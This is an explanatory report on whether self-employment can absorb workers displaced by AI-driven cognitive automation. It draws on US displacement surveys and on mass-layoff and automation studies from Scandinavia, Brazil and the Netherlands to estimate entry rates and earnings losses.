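# Can self-employment absorb workers displaced by cognitive automation?

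## What would it take for self-employment to absorb displaced workers?

Self-employment means earning a living from one's own business or clients rather than from an employer's wage. The self-employed include plumbers, shopkeepers, farmers, consultants, translators and the owners of firms with a hundred staff. People who have just lost a job regularly join them, some because the layoff prompts them to act on a plan they have had for years, and others because no employer will hire them. Economists have studied such people for decades, mostly after plant closures, recessions and cuts at single large firms.

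That research has a new use in studying cognitive automation, which is the use of software, now mainly artificial intelligence (AI), to do work that people did by reading, writing, calculating, designing or deciding. An accountant or copywriter who loses a job this way needs little capital to become self-employed, because they already own most of the equipment, and they can offer clients much the same service as before. But the clients can buy the software too, and many other displaced workers may start offering the same service at the same time.

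### Who is displaced, and who is self-employed

A displaced worker is someone who lost a job because the employer closed, moved, had too little work or abolished the position. This definition follows the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Worker Displacement* (2026), a survey repeated every two years, which found 7.4 million displaced adults for 2023 to 2025. A worker replaced by an AI system would normally be counted under "position abolished", along with people who lost jobs in ordinary reorganisations, so the official count cannot show how many people AI displaced.

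The bureau's main group of displaced workers is the long-tenured, who had held the lost job for three or more years. The group includes only wage and salary workers (*Nearly two-thirds of long-tenured displaced workers were reemployed in January 2026*, 2026), so it leaves out a freelance illustrator who loses every client to an image generator.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts as self-employed anyone who works for profit or fees in their own business, profession, trade or farm, even if the business makes no profit or runs at a loss. It therefore counts a consultant whose expenses use up all her fees the same way as a surgeon with a private practice.

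That group includes several overlapping categories. The solo self-employed have no employees. An incorporated business is a separate legal company, and its owner is often formally on its payroll. An unincorporated business is legally the same as its owner, and the Census Bureau's *Class of Worker* puts people who run one in a separate category. Freelancers sell services by the hour or the project, usually to several clients. Platform workers find customers through a website or app that typically handles the payment and keeps a cut. One person can fit most of these categories at once, such as a designer who has no staff, owns an incorporated business and gets half her commissions through a platform.

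People's motives for starting a business also matter. Necessity entrepreneurs start one because they lost a job or could not find one, while voluntary entrepreneurs do so without that pressure. In *Artificial Intelligence and Entrepreneurship*, Fossen, McLemore and Sorgner (2024) reviewed the early research and expected AI that automates jobs to increase the number of necessity entrepreneurs in a region. They expected AI that changes jobs without displacing people to increase the number of voluntary entrepreneurs, whose activity they call opportunity entrepreneurship. Most papers on AI and entrepreneurship at the time were conceptual, so these expectations rest more on reasoning than on measurement.

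### What absorption requires

Self-employment fully absorbs displaced workers only if they stay in it, earn enough to live on, and don't push out others who already do the work. If a city loses 10,000 office jobs and business registrations jump the next spring, the registrations show that people moved into self-employment, but not whether the new owners can pay rent or will still be in business two years later.

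A short identity splits the headcount into parts that researchers can study one at a time:

people absorbed = D × e × s × (1 − c)

D is the number of displaced workers, e is the share of them who enter self-employment, and s is the share of those entrants who are still self-employed at a chosen date, such as three years after the layoff. The last term, c, is the share crowded out. When new entrants take customers from people already in the trade, total work grows by less than the number of entrants, and c measures this shortfall. For example, if a new bookkeeper takes an established bookkeeper's clients and puts her out of work, total employment does not change.

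Because the terms multiply, a low value for any one of them limits the result, so high survival cannot make up for a tiny e. The terms also move together, which is easy to miss in studies that estimate only one. A policy that doubles e will probably bring in people with weaker ideas and less savings, which may lower s. A larger D puts more sellers in front of the same buyers, which raises c. Values estimated when few people were moving into self-employment may therefore overstate how many workers it can absorb when many do.

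People also leave self-employment for reasons other than failure. *Volatility in Measured Self-employment Hours*, a paper on the Bureau of Labor Statistics' data, cites research showing that people often use self-employment as a bridge between two wage jobs. Someone who freelances for eight months and then takes a salaried job lowers s but has arguably benefited from freelancing.

Pay requires a separate measure, r, which is self-employment income divided by earnings from the lost job. An r of 1 means that the worker has fully replaced the old income. Because r is a ratio, it does not show whether that income is enough to live on. A lawyer may be comfortable at an r of 0.5, while a data-entry clerk may run short of money every month at 0.9. The mean of r can also mislead, since a few very successful firms can raise it well above the typical entrant's r.

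### Why a plain comparison misleads

The tempting way to judge self-employment is to set the incomes of self-employed people beside those of employees. The two groups are not alike to begin with. People with savings, a working spouse, a full address book or a taste for risk find it easier to go out on their own. So, in a different way, do people whom nobody wants to hire. The observed gap in income mixes two things:

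observed gap = what self-employment did for those who chose it + the gap that would have existed anyway

The second part can be positive or negative. If two accountants lose their jobs and the one with ten loyal clients sets up alone while the other takes a salaried post, the value of those clients appears in the comparison as a gain from self-employment. Later income data are also distorted because the people who did worst have already closed their businesses, leaving only the survivors' incomes. Even a correct estimate for people who chose self-employment freely would be the wrong one for a government deciding whether to encourage more people to try it, because the government needs to know how those who would try it only with encouragement would fare.

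A mass-layoff study deals with part of the problem. The researcher starts from records that link workers to employers over many years and picks out firms that closed or shed a large part of their staff (30 percent is a common threshold) within a short period. Workers with several years at those firms form the displaced group. For each of them the researcher finds a similar worker, of the same age, pay, industry and length of service, at a firm that made no such cut. Both groups then run forward in the data for years, and the estimate is a difference between two changes:

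effect = (displaced after − displaced before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

This comparison relies on large layoffs because an employer who dismisses one person has chosen that person, perhaps for poor work, while closing a whole office involves no such choice. If the earnings of the laid-off workers and the comparison group moved in parallel before the layoff, the layoff probably caused the gap that opens afterwards.

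Suppose that three years later, 8 in 100 displaced workers are self-employed, compared with 3 in 100 people in the comparison group. The layoff then caused five of the eight moves, and the other three people would have become self-employed anyway. The identity counts all eight because they all need a living. They correspond to e × s, the displaced workers who entered self-employment and are still in it three years later. Five is the better figure for judging how much job loss pushes people into business.

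The method alone cannot show whether the eight were right to become self-employed. They did not choose to be laid off, but they did choose what to do next, so the selection problem returns at that step. To solve it, a researcher needs something else that encouraged some displaced workers to become self-employed and not others, such as a subsidy with a cut-off date.

The results are also hard to apply to AI. After a mass layoff at one firm, other employers still hire engineers and clients still buy engineering work. Cognitive automation can weaken demand for an occupation everywhere at once, including demand for freelancers. It would also hurt workers in the comparison group, so the gap between the groups would understate the damage. Mass-layoff studies also miss employers that automate one job at a time or stop replacing people who leave, because these employers never lay off enough workers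 at once to be included.

### What the data miss

Household surveys gather information directly from people, so they can capture work that appears in no company's records. But the January 2026 displacement survey, which covered jobs lost since January 2023, recorded people's work at the time of the interview, so it would miss a business opened in mid-2023 and closed a year later. Surveys also include few displaced people who became self-employed, and they easily miss side work. Respondents do not always classify themselves as statisticians would, because "self-employed" is a less clear category than "works for the government".

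Tax records are far larger and follow the same person from year to year. But they include only declared income, after business expenses that may cover part of the cost of a car or a spare room, so they tend to understate what the self-employed live on. They rarely show why a job ended or how many hours a person worked. An owner who draws a salary from an incorporated business can look like any other employee.

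The monthly US survey of employers has a bigger gap. According to *Volatility in Measured Self-employment Hours*, it counts the incorporated self-employed as employees of their own businesses but omits the unincorporated. An analyst who leaves a bank's payroll and starts freelancing without forming a company drops out of its job count while still working.

### How much displacement AI has caused so far

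No wave of layoffs is visible in the US totals. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) put unemployment at 4.0 percent in November, down from 4.5 percent a year earlier. The number of people unemployed for less than five weeks, which should rise first if layoffs increase, fell by 623,000 over the year. Employers were not adding jobs either, as payrolls changed by −6,000 in November.

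Totals can hide movements between occupations, so researchers rank occupations by AI exposure, which measures how much their tasks overlap with what AI can do. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review of this work by Neale Mahoney, Erika McEntarfer and Karsen Wahal for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, reports that unemployment had risen since 2022 by 0.77 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.85 among the least exposed. This suggests a generally weaker job market rather than automation. In a Census Bureau survey, only 5 percent of firms reported any effect of AI on employment, and gains were as common as losses. The three economists also doubt the explanation for many of the layoffs that companies blame on AI, some of which seem to free up cash for AI spending or undo pandemic over-hiring.

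Findings that generative AI has had no effect on employment are less reassuring than they sound, according to *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026). The paper starts from surveys in which US workers spent 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their hours using generative AI and saved 1.4 to 2.2 percent of their hours by it. In the extreme case, where employers turn every saved hour into lower employment, the employment response would be 0.36 per unit of AI time. Meng and Chen re-ran one of the best-known "no effect" comparisons and found that the data allow a response of up to 0.39. A second comparison allows up to 0.45, against a benchmark of 0.35, so neither can exclude even the extreme case. The result depends on assumptions, among them that AI hours rise in proportion to exposure, and Meng and Chen made some of their choices after seeing the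 data. As a rough guide to the losses that could go unnoticed, rather than an estimate of what has happened, 1.4 to 2.2 percent of the 165 million or so Americans in work would be 2.3 to 3.6 million jobs.

The studies that find an effect mostly find it among young workers. Meng and Chen report that Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, in the latest revision of their study of payroll records, found a 19 percent employment gap for 22-to-25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations. Lee Tucker found a 12.4 percent decline for ages 22 to 24 and attributed up to a quarter of it to interest-rate policy. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that new graduates with the most exposed degrees had initial employment 5 percentage points lower and earnings 13 percent lower, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

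The timing makes it hard to attribute the decline in hiring to AI alone. Hiring in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, when AI models could do little, and young workers in these occupations suffered similar relative declines around the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09. But with added controls, the drop in the payroll data becomes notable only in 2024, when AI is a more plausible cause.

Job advertisements also suggest that employers adjust through hiring. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, scored the tasks in 9.4 million US postings from January 2021 to June 2025. From the third quarter of 2023, the average posting contained less work that AI could speed up. A shift in hiring towards other jobs explained 52 percent of that decline and rewritten tasks within similar jobs explained 39 percent, and employers can make both changes without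 dismissing anyone.

The largest recent figure fits this pattern. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports its estimate that the US has 31.9 million white-collar jobs, about 1.5 million fewer than if the 2005 to 2019 trend had continued. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the gap to reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and they caution that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it. If the count uses employer payrolls, as counts of jobs by sector usually do, it leaves out freelancers, so some of the people who were not hired may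 be working for themselves.

People who never got a first job are not displaced workers, so D excludes them. We can learn little about them from research on layoffs, because mass-layoff studies begin with workers who have years of service. A 23-year-old who cannot get hired has no severance pay, no former clients to call and little experience to sell. These people may well try freelancing anyway, and would then compete with displaced workers for customers, which would raise c. We cannot calculate r for them, because they have no lost earnings to divide by.

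## How many laid-off workers become self-employed?

In the United States, 7.8 percent of long-tenured displaced workers who were working again in January 2026 were self-employed or unpaid family workers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 7. Long-tenured displaced workers who lost full-time wage and salary jobs*. Unpaid family workers, who help in a relative's business for no wage, are usually few. The table covers people who, between January 2023 and December 2025, lost a full-time job they had held for at least three years. Of the 1,942,000 who were working again, 1,593,000 were full-time employees, 197,000 were part-time employees, and 152,000 were self-employed or unpaid family workers.

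The 7.8 percent figure leaves out people who were still not working, so it overstates the self-employed share of everyone who lost a job. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Displaced Workers Summary* (2026), 66.1 percent of long-tenured displaced workers had found work of some kind by the interview, 18.3 percent were unemployed and 15.7 percent had left the labour force. If people who lost full-time jobs returned to work at that average rate, 5.2 percent of them (0.661 × 7.8) were self-employed. Dividing the 152,000 self-employed people by all 3.3 million long-tenured displaced workers gives 4.6 percent, which is slightly too low because the 3.3 million include people who lost part-time jobs.

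The share varies a good deal with the industry people came from.

| Industry of lost job | Working again (thousands) | Self-employed or unpaid family workers (thousands) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education and health services | 232 | 36 | 15.5% |
| Professional and business services | 281 | 38 | 13.5% |
| Transportation and utilities | 78 | 9 | 11.5% |
| Information | 82 | 9 | 11.0% |
| Government | 82 | 8 | 9.8% |
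| Financial activities | 173 | 15 | 8.7% |
| Construction | 138 | 9 | 6.5% |
| Manufacturing | 440 | 14 | 3.2% |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 235 | 6 | 2.6% |

Among laid-off workers who had found work again, those from professional and business services, which include law, accounting, consulting and advertising, were about four times as likely to be self-employed as those from manufacturing. When people still out of work are counted, the self-employed shares fall to roughly 7 percent for professional and business services and 2 percent for manufacturing. Industry is only a loose guide to occupation, because manufacturing includes accountants at car plants, and professional and business services include office cleaners and security guards.

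These rows also rest on very few interviews. Each adult in the survey represents about 3,000 people, so the 152,000 are perhaps 50 respondents, and the 14,000 from manufacturing perhaps five. One or two different answers would noticeably change any row. Combining industries makes the figures somewhat more reliable. Of the 536,000 re-employed workers from information, finance, and professional and business services, 62,000 (11.6 percent) were self-employed, compared with 29,000 of the 813,000 (3.6 percent) from manufacturing, construction and trade. A gap that wide is probably not due to chance.

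The count is probably too low, for two reasons. The bureau's published tables normally count owners of incorporated businesses as wage and salary workers. If this table does too, a laid-off consultant who formed a company is among the 1,593,000, not the 152,000. The count also misses people who became self-employed but had stopped by the time of the survey, so the 5 percent estimates e × s, not e.

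The survey gives less information about the 4.1 million people who lost jobs they had held for under three years. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table 8. Total displaced workers by selected characteristics and employment status* includes them but does not separate the self-employed from employees. Of the 7.4 million displaced workers in the table, 3.0 million lost managerial or professional jobs and another 673,000 lost office and administrative support jobs, so about half had worked with information. If 5 percent of that half were self-employed, that would be about 180,000 people from three years of layoffs.

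### How much job loss adds

Some of the 152,000 would have become self-employed even if they hadn't been laid off. The best studies that account for this come from Sweden, Norway and Brazil.

*Displacement and Self–Employment Entry* (von Greiff, 2009) found that losing a job in a plant closure almost doubled a person's chance of entering self-employment in the following year. Von Greiff used Swedish records on everyone who lost a job when a plant closed in 1987 or 1988, along with a random sample of 200,000 employed people. She matched displaced workers with others whose recorded characteristics had made them about equally likely to lose a job. Displacement raised the rate of entry by 1.2 percentage points, or 87 percent, which implies that about 2.6 percent of the displaced workers became self-employed, compared with about 1.4 percent of the comparison group. Her theory was that displaced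 workers will accept lower expected earnings from a business because their alternative is unemployment or a worse-paid job.

*Entrepreneurship after displacement* (Nyström 2018), a larger and more recent Swedish study, has no comparison group but gives a good idea of how many displaced workers become self-employed. It followed 589,041 people aged 25 to 55 whose workplaces closed between 2001 and 2010. One year later, 3.5 percent had become self-employed, meaning that self-employment was their main source of income. The rates for the second and third years were 2.5 and 1.9 percent. Not all of these people were new to business, since 3 percent of the sample had some business income in the year before the closure. Other Swedish figures that Nyström cites are lower, at about 2 percent within a year. Her sample includes many small workplaces, where staff see more of how a business runs, and she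 found that people from smaller workplaces were more likely to start a business.

The biggest effects come from Norway. Røed and Skogstrøm (2010), in *Creative Unemployment*, began with about 111,000 men and 40,000 women who worked full time at the end of 2001 for private firms with a single site and at least 25 staff. They excluded anyone over 50, as well as owners, board members and chief executives, who might have contributed to a firm's failure. They then checked what had happened to each firm and worker by 2005. They relied on bankruptcies because many apparent mass layoffs in employment records are takeovers or reorganisations. They used the 2001 workforce, from before the firms failed, because the workers who remain at the end are seldom representative of those who would have been there had the firm survived.

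By 2005, 6.7 percent of the men from bankrupt firms were entrepreneurs, compared with 2.4 percent of the men from stable or growing firms. For women, the figures were 2.6 and 1.0 percent. After adjusting for age, education, industry, region and firm size, Røed and Skogstrøm estimate that working in a firm that was about to go bankrupt raised the likelihood of becoming an entrepreneur by 3.7 percentage points (155 percent) for men and 1.8 points (180 percent) for women. The published version, *Job Loss and Entrepreneurship* (Røed and Skogstrøm, 2014), reports the same percentage increases.

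Røed and Skogstrøm think even 3.7 points is an underestimate, because people at stable firms lose jobs too. Nearly all the men at bankrupt firms were displaced, and about 64 percent of them registered as unemployed at some point in the four years, compared with 14 percent of men from stable firms. If job losers register at the same rate everywhere, about 22 percent of the men at stable firms must also have lost a job. Dividing the 3.7 points by the share of those men who kept their jobs raises the effect to about 4.8 points. This correction depends on the assumption about registration, which they call questionable. People who leave a healthy firm with a severance package may never register as unemployed.

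There are reasons to expect smaller numbers elsewhere. The Norwegian definition of an entrepreneur includes employees who own a substantial share of the company they work for, and around 55 percent of the entrepreneurs in the study had gone into limited companies this way. A count of the unincorporated self-employed would miss them. The study also used a four-year window, compared with one year in von Greiff's. The effect was also smaller at larger employers. At firms with 50 or more staff, it was 2.3 percentage points for men, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 3.7, and for women it could have been zero. The male sample had only 33 bankruptcies among these firms, so the smaller effect may be due to chance, but it is relevant here because many office jobs are at large employers.

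Some of the effect may come from staff who buy up the remains of their old firm and carry on, which would be weak evidence about people whose line of work has gone. When Røed and Skogstrøm excluded everyone who became an active owner in exactly the industry they had left, the effect for men fell only from 3.7 to 3.4 points. The test is incomplete because the records did not include an industry for entrepreneurs who had no company.

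The Norwegian records also capture people a snapshot misses, those who tried self-employment and quit. Over the four years, 8.8 percent of the men from bankrupt firms tried entrepreneurship, and about three-quarters of those who tried were still entrepreneurs in 2005. If laid-off Americans quit at a similar rate, the 5 percent in business in January 2026 would mean that nearly 7 percent had tried.

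There is little comparable evidence for the United States. Røed and Skogstrøm cite a 1999 study in which Henry Farber compared displaced and non-displaced workers in American household surveys. Farber found that displaced workers were more likely to be in temporary or part-time work and less likely to be self-employed. The study is old and did not isolate mass layoffs, but it is a reason not to assume that the Nordic effects hold in a country with different taxes, benefits and health insurance.

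### Brazil, before and after easier registration

In 2009 Brazil made it much simpler to register as self-employed, which allows a test that the Nordic countries do not. Under the new format, a business with at most one employee could usually register with a single online form. Its owner paid a fixed monthly tax of about 50 reais whatever they earned, did not need an accountant and gained some social security cover, including sickness and maternity benefits. Setting up an ordinary business still took 83 days in 2013.

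*Job Loss and the Distributional Effects of Self-Employment Spells* (Dal-Ri, 2024) compared workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in 2007 and 2008, before the reform, with workers laid off in 2012 and 2013, after it. It matched each of them with a worker of the same age, pay, industry, state and length of service who had not been laid off. Before the reform, job loss raised the share of workers registering as self-employed in the year of the layoff by 0.31 percentage points. After the reform, it raised that share by 0.67 points in the year of the layoff and by 0.91 points in the following year.

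The effect of a layoff on registration varied greatly with pay in both periods. Among the worst-paid quarter of workers, a layoff had no detectable effect before 2009 and an effect of 0.57 percentage points later. Among the best-paid quarter, the effect rose from 0.79 to 1.54 points. Dal-Ri says low-paid workers closed about a third of the gap, since 0.57 is a little over a third of 1.54. But the gap grew in percentage points, because well-paid workers also used the new format.

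Dal-Ri's data covered only registered businesses, and many people in Brazil work for themselves without registering, so the increase doesn't show that self-employment among the laid-off doubled. He cites Rocha and de Farias, who found that the reform brought existing self-employed workers into the formal system without raising their total number. Some of the workers laid off in 2007 were presumably doing the same work without registering. The reform is also a limited guide for lawyers or engineers, since it mainly covered trades that need no degree, such as hairdressing, building and photography, and capped annual revenue at 60,000 reais from 2011.

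### Large multiples of small numbers

*What Does it Take to Be a Business Owner?* (Dal-Ri, 2024) tracks 294,701 workers laid off between 2012 and 2014, and an equal number of matched workers, quarter by quarter. Two quarters after the layoff, the displaced workers were 0.16 percentage points more likely to start a business in that quarter, an increase of four times the baseline rate of 0.04 percent. Out of 10,000 laid-off workers, about 20 opened a business in that quarter, compared with the 4 who would have done so anyway.

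| Study | What it measured | Comparison workers | Displaced workers | Extra per 1,000 displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| von Greiff, Sweden | Entry in the year after a closure | 1.4% | 2.6% | 12 |
| Røed and Skogstrøm, Norway, men | In business by 2005 | 2.4% | 6.1% | 37 |
| Røed and Skogstrøm, Norway, women | In business by 2005 | 1.0% | 2.8% | 18 |
| Dal-Ri, Brazil | Start-ups in a single quarter | 0.04% | 0.20% | 1.6 |

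The Norwegian figures for displaced workers are the rate at stable firms plus the adjusted effect, so they differ slightly from the raw rates above. The rows cover different periods, and the Brazilian row is a rate per quarter. Even if the effect in Brazil had stayed at its peak for three years, it would have added fewer than 2 entrants per 100 laid-off workers, and it actually declined after the first few quarters.

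People with steady jobs rarely leave them to start a business, so even a large proportional increase leaves the rate low. Among the Norwegian men, displacement multiplied the rate found at stable firms by about two and a half. It would have had to multiply that rate by more than eight for a fifth of the displaced men to end up in business.

Far more laid-off workers stopped working altogether than became entrepreneurs. In 2005, 26 percent of the men from bankrupt firms had no work of any kind, compared with 10 percent of the men from stable firms. For women, the figures were 49 and 18 percent. Relative to stable firms, between three and four extra men from bankrupt firms were out of work for each extra man who became an entrepreneur.

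Røed and Skogstrøm estimate that job loss accounted for 56 percent of men's moves from full-time employment into entrepreneurship and 68 percent of women's. These are shares of the people who went into business, so they can be high even though only a small minority of those who lost a job did so.

Surveys of motive, by contrast, suggest that few people start businesses for lack of other work. In the international survey that Røed and Skogstrøm cite, only 3 percent of Norwegian entrepreneurs said they were in business because they could find no better work, while 85 percent said they were pursuing an opportunity. Some people may not want to admit to the first reason. Others may truthfully report an opportunity but have acted on it only after losing their jobs, like a laid-off engineer who had an idea for a business but never pursued it while she had a salary. Counts of necessity entrepreneurs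 based on stated motives therefore probably miss many people who started a business because they were laid off.

Across whole countries, the evidence suggests that between 2 and 7 in 100 displaced workers are self-employed one to four years later, and that about half or more of them would not be if they had kept their jobs. Layoffs at a single employer can produce higher rates, as they did among Nokia's engineers in Finland.

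### Which laid-off workers take the step

Averages like these combine manual and professional workers. The rates among office and professional workers matter more for cognitive automation, and they are generally higher.

Nyström compared the odds of becoming an entrepreneur in each white-collar occupation with the odds in a reference group made up mostly of service, manual and production workers. When few people do something, an odds ratio of 2 means roughly that one group is twice as likely to do it. In the first year after a closure, the odds ratio was 2.2 for managers, 1.4 for specialists such as architects, business administrators and lawyers, and close to 1.1 for engineers, technicians and nurses. It was 0.85 for office and customer service workers, so they were less likely to go into business than the reference group. A degree by itself made little difference once she had allowed for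 occupation.

Already having a business had by far the largest effect in her data. People with some business income in the year before the closure had almost ten times the odds of living mainly from self-employment a year later. The layoff may only have turned their sideline into their main job.

The Brazilian results support the same conclusion. A layoff raised business formation by 0.53 percentage points among graduates two quarters later, compared with 0.16 points among laid-off workers in general. Among former managers, the effect reached 0.60 points after five quarters. Graduates did not keep up their peak rate, but if they had done so for three years, about 6 in 100 would have started a business because of the layoff. These figures may be too low for some professions, because Dal-Ri could not identify the owners of 29 percent of new businesses, and those businesses are concentrated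 among licensed professionals such as doctors, lawyers and architects. He thinks such people seldom start a practice because of a layoff, which may be right for doctors but is less obvious for an in-house lawyer whose department has closed.

The office workers whom AI displaces are therefore unlikely to become self-employed at the same rate. A redundant finance director or management consultant is more likely than average to go into business, while a payroll clerk or call-centre worker is less likely to and probably needs the option more. In the American survey, 27.8 percent of people who had lost office and administrative support jobs were unemployed in January 2026, compared with 15.5 percent of those who had lost professional jobs. The rate for office and administrative support was the highest of any occupation group the Bureau of Labor Statistics lists.

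### Does automation push people into self-employment?

Plant closures and bankruptcies are only a stand-in for automation, but a few researchers have looked at technology directly.

The closest thing to a test is a Dutch study, *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020). It uses an annual survey, covering 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016, in which firms report their spending on automation services from outside suppliers. This spending tends to come in bursts, so the study defines an automation event as a year in which a firm's automation spending, as a share of its costs, was at least three times its usual level. It then compares employees who had been at the firm for three years or more with similar employees at firms that automated at a different time. Employees at firms that never automated would have been a poor comparison group, because employment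 at automating firms was already on a different path.

Automation made these long-serving workers more likely to leave. After five years they were 0.3 percentage points more likely to be self-employed, a 6 percent increase over the comparison group's rate of 5.2 percent. Early retirement also rose by 0.3 points, from a base of 1.7 percent. Bessen and colleagues concluded that self-employment was unlikely to make up for much of the lost pay, which they estimated at 10 percent of a year's earnings over five years. The self-employment estimate comes from their 2020 draft. The published version, *What happens to workers at firms that automate?* (*Review of Economics and Statistics*, 2025), reports a loss of 9 percent.

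The Dutch 0.3 points and the Norwegian 3.7 measure different things. The Dutch figure is an average over everyone who worked at an automating firm, and most of them kept their jobs. *Automatic Reaction* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2023) notes that automation displaces far fewer workers than a mass layoff does, and more gradually. As an illustration, if automation caused 5 in every 100 long-serving employees to leave, and all the extra self-employment came from them, the 0.3 extra self-employed per 100 employees would be 6 percent of the leavers, about what the mass-layoff studies would predict. The Dutch result is therefore compatible with workers displaced by automation becoming self-employed about as often as people who lose their jobs in other ways.

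It is harder to judge how far this finding applies to AI. The automation spending ranged from self-service checkouts and warehouse systems to automated customer service, and the data do not identify workers' occupations. Bessen and colleagues analysed large investments in computers separately and found that they led to no extra departures or loss of earnings. It is not clear whether AI is more like the automation or the computers. A firm that buys chatbot subscriptions for a few euros per worker might also never show a spending burst.

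Other evidence combines survey data with scores of AI exposure. The European Union's survey of income and living conditions interviews the same people in successive years and records their moves between jobs, self-employment and unemployment. Across 30 European countries between 2014 and 2019, 0.79 percent of employees became solo self-employed from one year to the next, and 0.27 percent became self-employed with staff. Researchers can then score each employee's occupation for AI exposure, usually with an index by Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans (2018) that links recent advances in AI to the abilities each occupation requires.

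Employees in more exposed occupations were slightly more likely to move into solo self-employment. A rise of one standard deviation in the index, the typical distance of an occupation from the average, was associated with a rise of 0.05 percentage points in the share doing so each year, or 5 more people in 10,000. That is about an eighth of the average rate in the sample used for the estimate. The association was clearest among people with the least education, at 0.12 points, and was too weak to distinguish from zero among secondary-school leavers and graduates. It appeared among the lower-paid 80 percent of employees but not the top 20 percent.

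The evidence is mixed on whether AI was already pushing people with poor prospects into self-employment. The pattern by education and pay fits that interpretation, as does the lack of a clear link between AI exposure and starting a business that employs others. But the estimates for the separate groups are imprecise, and the difference between the least educated and graduates could easily be chance. Exposed employees were also less likely to become unemployed, by 0.33 points for the same rise in the index, which makes it hard to argue that AI was destroying jobs in their occupations.

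Results for older kinds of automation are even less supportive. Workers in jobs full of routine manual tasks, which are the easiest to automate, were less likely than others to become self-employed, with or without employees. They may have had reason to leave but lacked the savings, contacts or saleable skills to work for themselves.

Frank Fossen and Alina Sorgner reached a different result for the United States. Using data for 2011 to 2018 and the same index of AI progress, they found that employees in more exposed occupations were less likely to start an unincorporated business and more likely to start an incorporated one. Workers who scored high on a separate measure of what they call destructive digitalisation, which puts jobs at risk, were more likely to start unincorporated businesses. This split fits what Fossen, Sorgner and a third economist expected of necessity and voluntary entrepreneurs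 in their review. The European data show it less clearly. The studies differ in the years they cover, how finely they divide occupations and whether they follow people quarterly or yearly. Solo self-employment is also much rarer in the United States, at just under 4 percent of employment in 2019 against about 10 percent in the European Union.

Another weakness of exposure studies as evidence on displaced workers is that they follow moves that begin in a paid job, most of which may be voluntary. If a translator loses her job in March, is unemployed when the interviewer calls and starts freelancing the next spring, the survey records a move into unemployment and a separate move out of it. Neither the exposure index nor the survey connects her freelancing to the technology that displaced her.

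All of this work predates generative AI. The Dutch data end in 2016, the American in 2018 and the European in 2019. An index of AI progress published in 2018 ranks occupations by what AI could do then, before it could draft a contract or write working software. Counts of business applications run to 2026, but an application does not record whether the applicant had just lost a job.

In a typical year of the European survey, 24.6 percent of unemployed people had moved into paid jobs by the next interview, and only about 2.5 percent into self-employment. That ten-to-one ratio depends on employers hiring. If cognitive automation kept unemployed people from finding paid jobs, and just a tenth of those who would have found one worked for themselves instead, the share moving into self-employment would roughly double.

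## What do displaced workers earn when they work for themselves?

Displaced workers who become self-employed report larger falls in income than those who return to wage jobs. Some of the difference reflects which workers become self-employed and how people report business income, and some is probably a real loss of income. The old salary is a poor benchmark for judging that loss, because many workers who return to wage jobs don't earn as much as before either.

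### Pay after a return to wage work

In January 2026, about 49 percent of long-tenured displaced workers who had gone from one full-time wage job to another were earning at least their old pay, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Two years earlier, it was about 62 percent. The share moves with the economy. In the bureau's earlier surveys, it was 43 percent in January 2004 and 55 percent in January 2008. Among those who reported both their old and new pay in 2026, 27 percent had taken a cut of a fifth or more. Of the people from information, finance, and professional and business services, 55 percent were earning at least their old pay, compared with 44 percent of those from manufacturing, though each of these two shares is based on perhaps a hundred interviews.

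The Bureau of Labor Statistics' earnings comparison sorts full-time employees into four bands but leaves out the self-employed, part-time employees and everyone still without work. Of all long-tenured displaced workers, only between a fifth and a quarter had a full-time wage job that paid at least as much as the one they lost.

Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2020), in *Sources of Displaced Workers' Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied why people in Washington State who lost jobs during the Great Recession went on to earn less. Their data covered hours as well as earnings, so they could separate the effect of shorter hours from that of lower hourly pay. Most of the loss came from hourly pay, which fell at the time of the layoff and recovered slowly. Seventy percent of the workers moved to employers whose general pay level was the same or higher, and losing a higher-paying employer explained only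 17 percent of the fall in earnings. More than half of the wage loss came from the end of a good match, which is the extra value that a particular worker has in a particular job. A claims analyst who knows one insurer's systems and staff loses that value whether she joins another insurer or goes freelance, unless her old employer takes her back as a contractor.

Earnings also depend heavily on how long people go without work. *Job Displacement and Earnings Losses* (Fallick, Haltiwanger and colleagues, 2024) followed long-serving workers who left their firms during mass layoffs. Those who started a new job in the same quarter lost no earnings on average. Those who went a year or more without a job were still earning over $3,000 less per quarter six years later. The pattern held in strong and weak labour markets and among people who had left the same firm, so neither bad local conditions nor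 a bad employer easily explains it.

These results come from unemployment insurance records, the best American data on earnings after layoffs. The records generally omit people who run unincorporated businesses, so someone who freelances for a year and then takes a job looks the same as someone who spent the year unemployed. Too few people freelance in this way for the omission to explain much of the average loss.

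### Larger losses for those who go into business

In *Out of the frying pan into the fire*, Patel (2024) used the US displacement surveys from 1986 to 2020 to compare displaced workers who became self-employed with those who found another wage job. The self-employed had larger earnings losses. People whose old occupations had high vocational specificity, meaning skills that transfer poorly to other work, were more likely to become self-employed.

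Patel's article is inconsistent about people who also change industry. Their losses grow as the new business gets further from the old industry, according to the abstract, but shrink according to the plain-English summary printed alongside it. The abstract's version fits better with other research. The Complexity Science Hub, a research institute in Vienna, reports that displaced workers lost most when their new jobs made little use of their old skills, and least when they moved to jobs that demanded more skills than before. Those were wage jobs, but the same pattern should hold for self-employment, so a bookkeeper who opens a bookkeeping practice should keep more of her earning power than one who opens a café.

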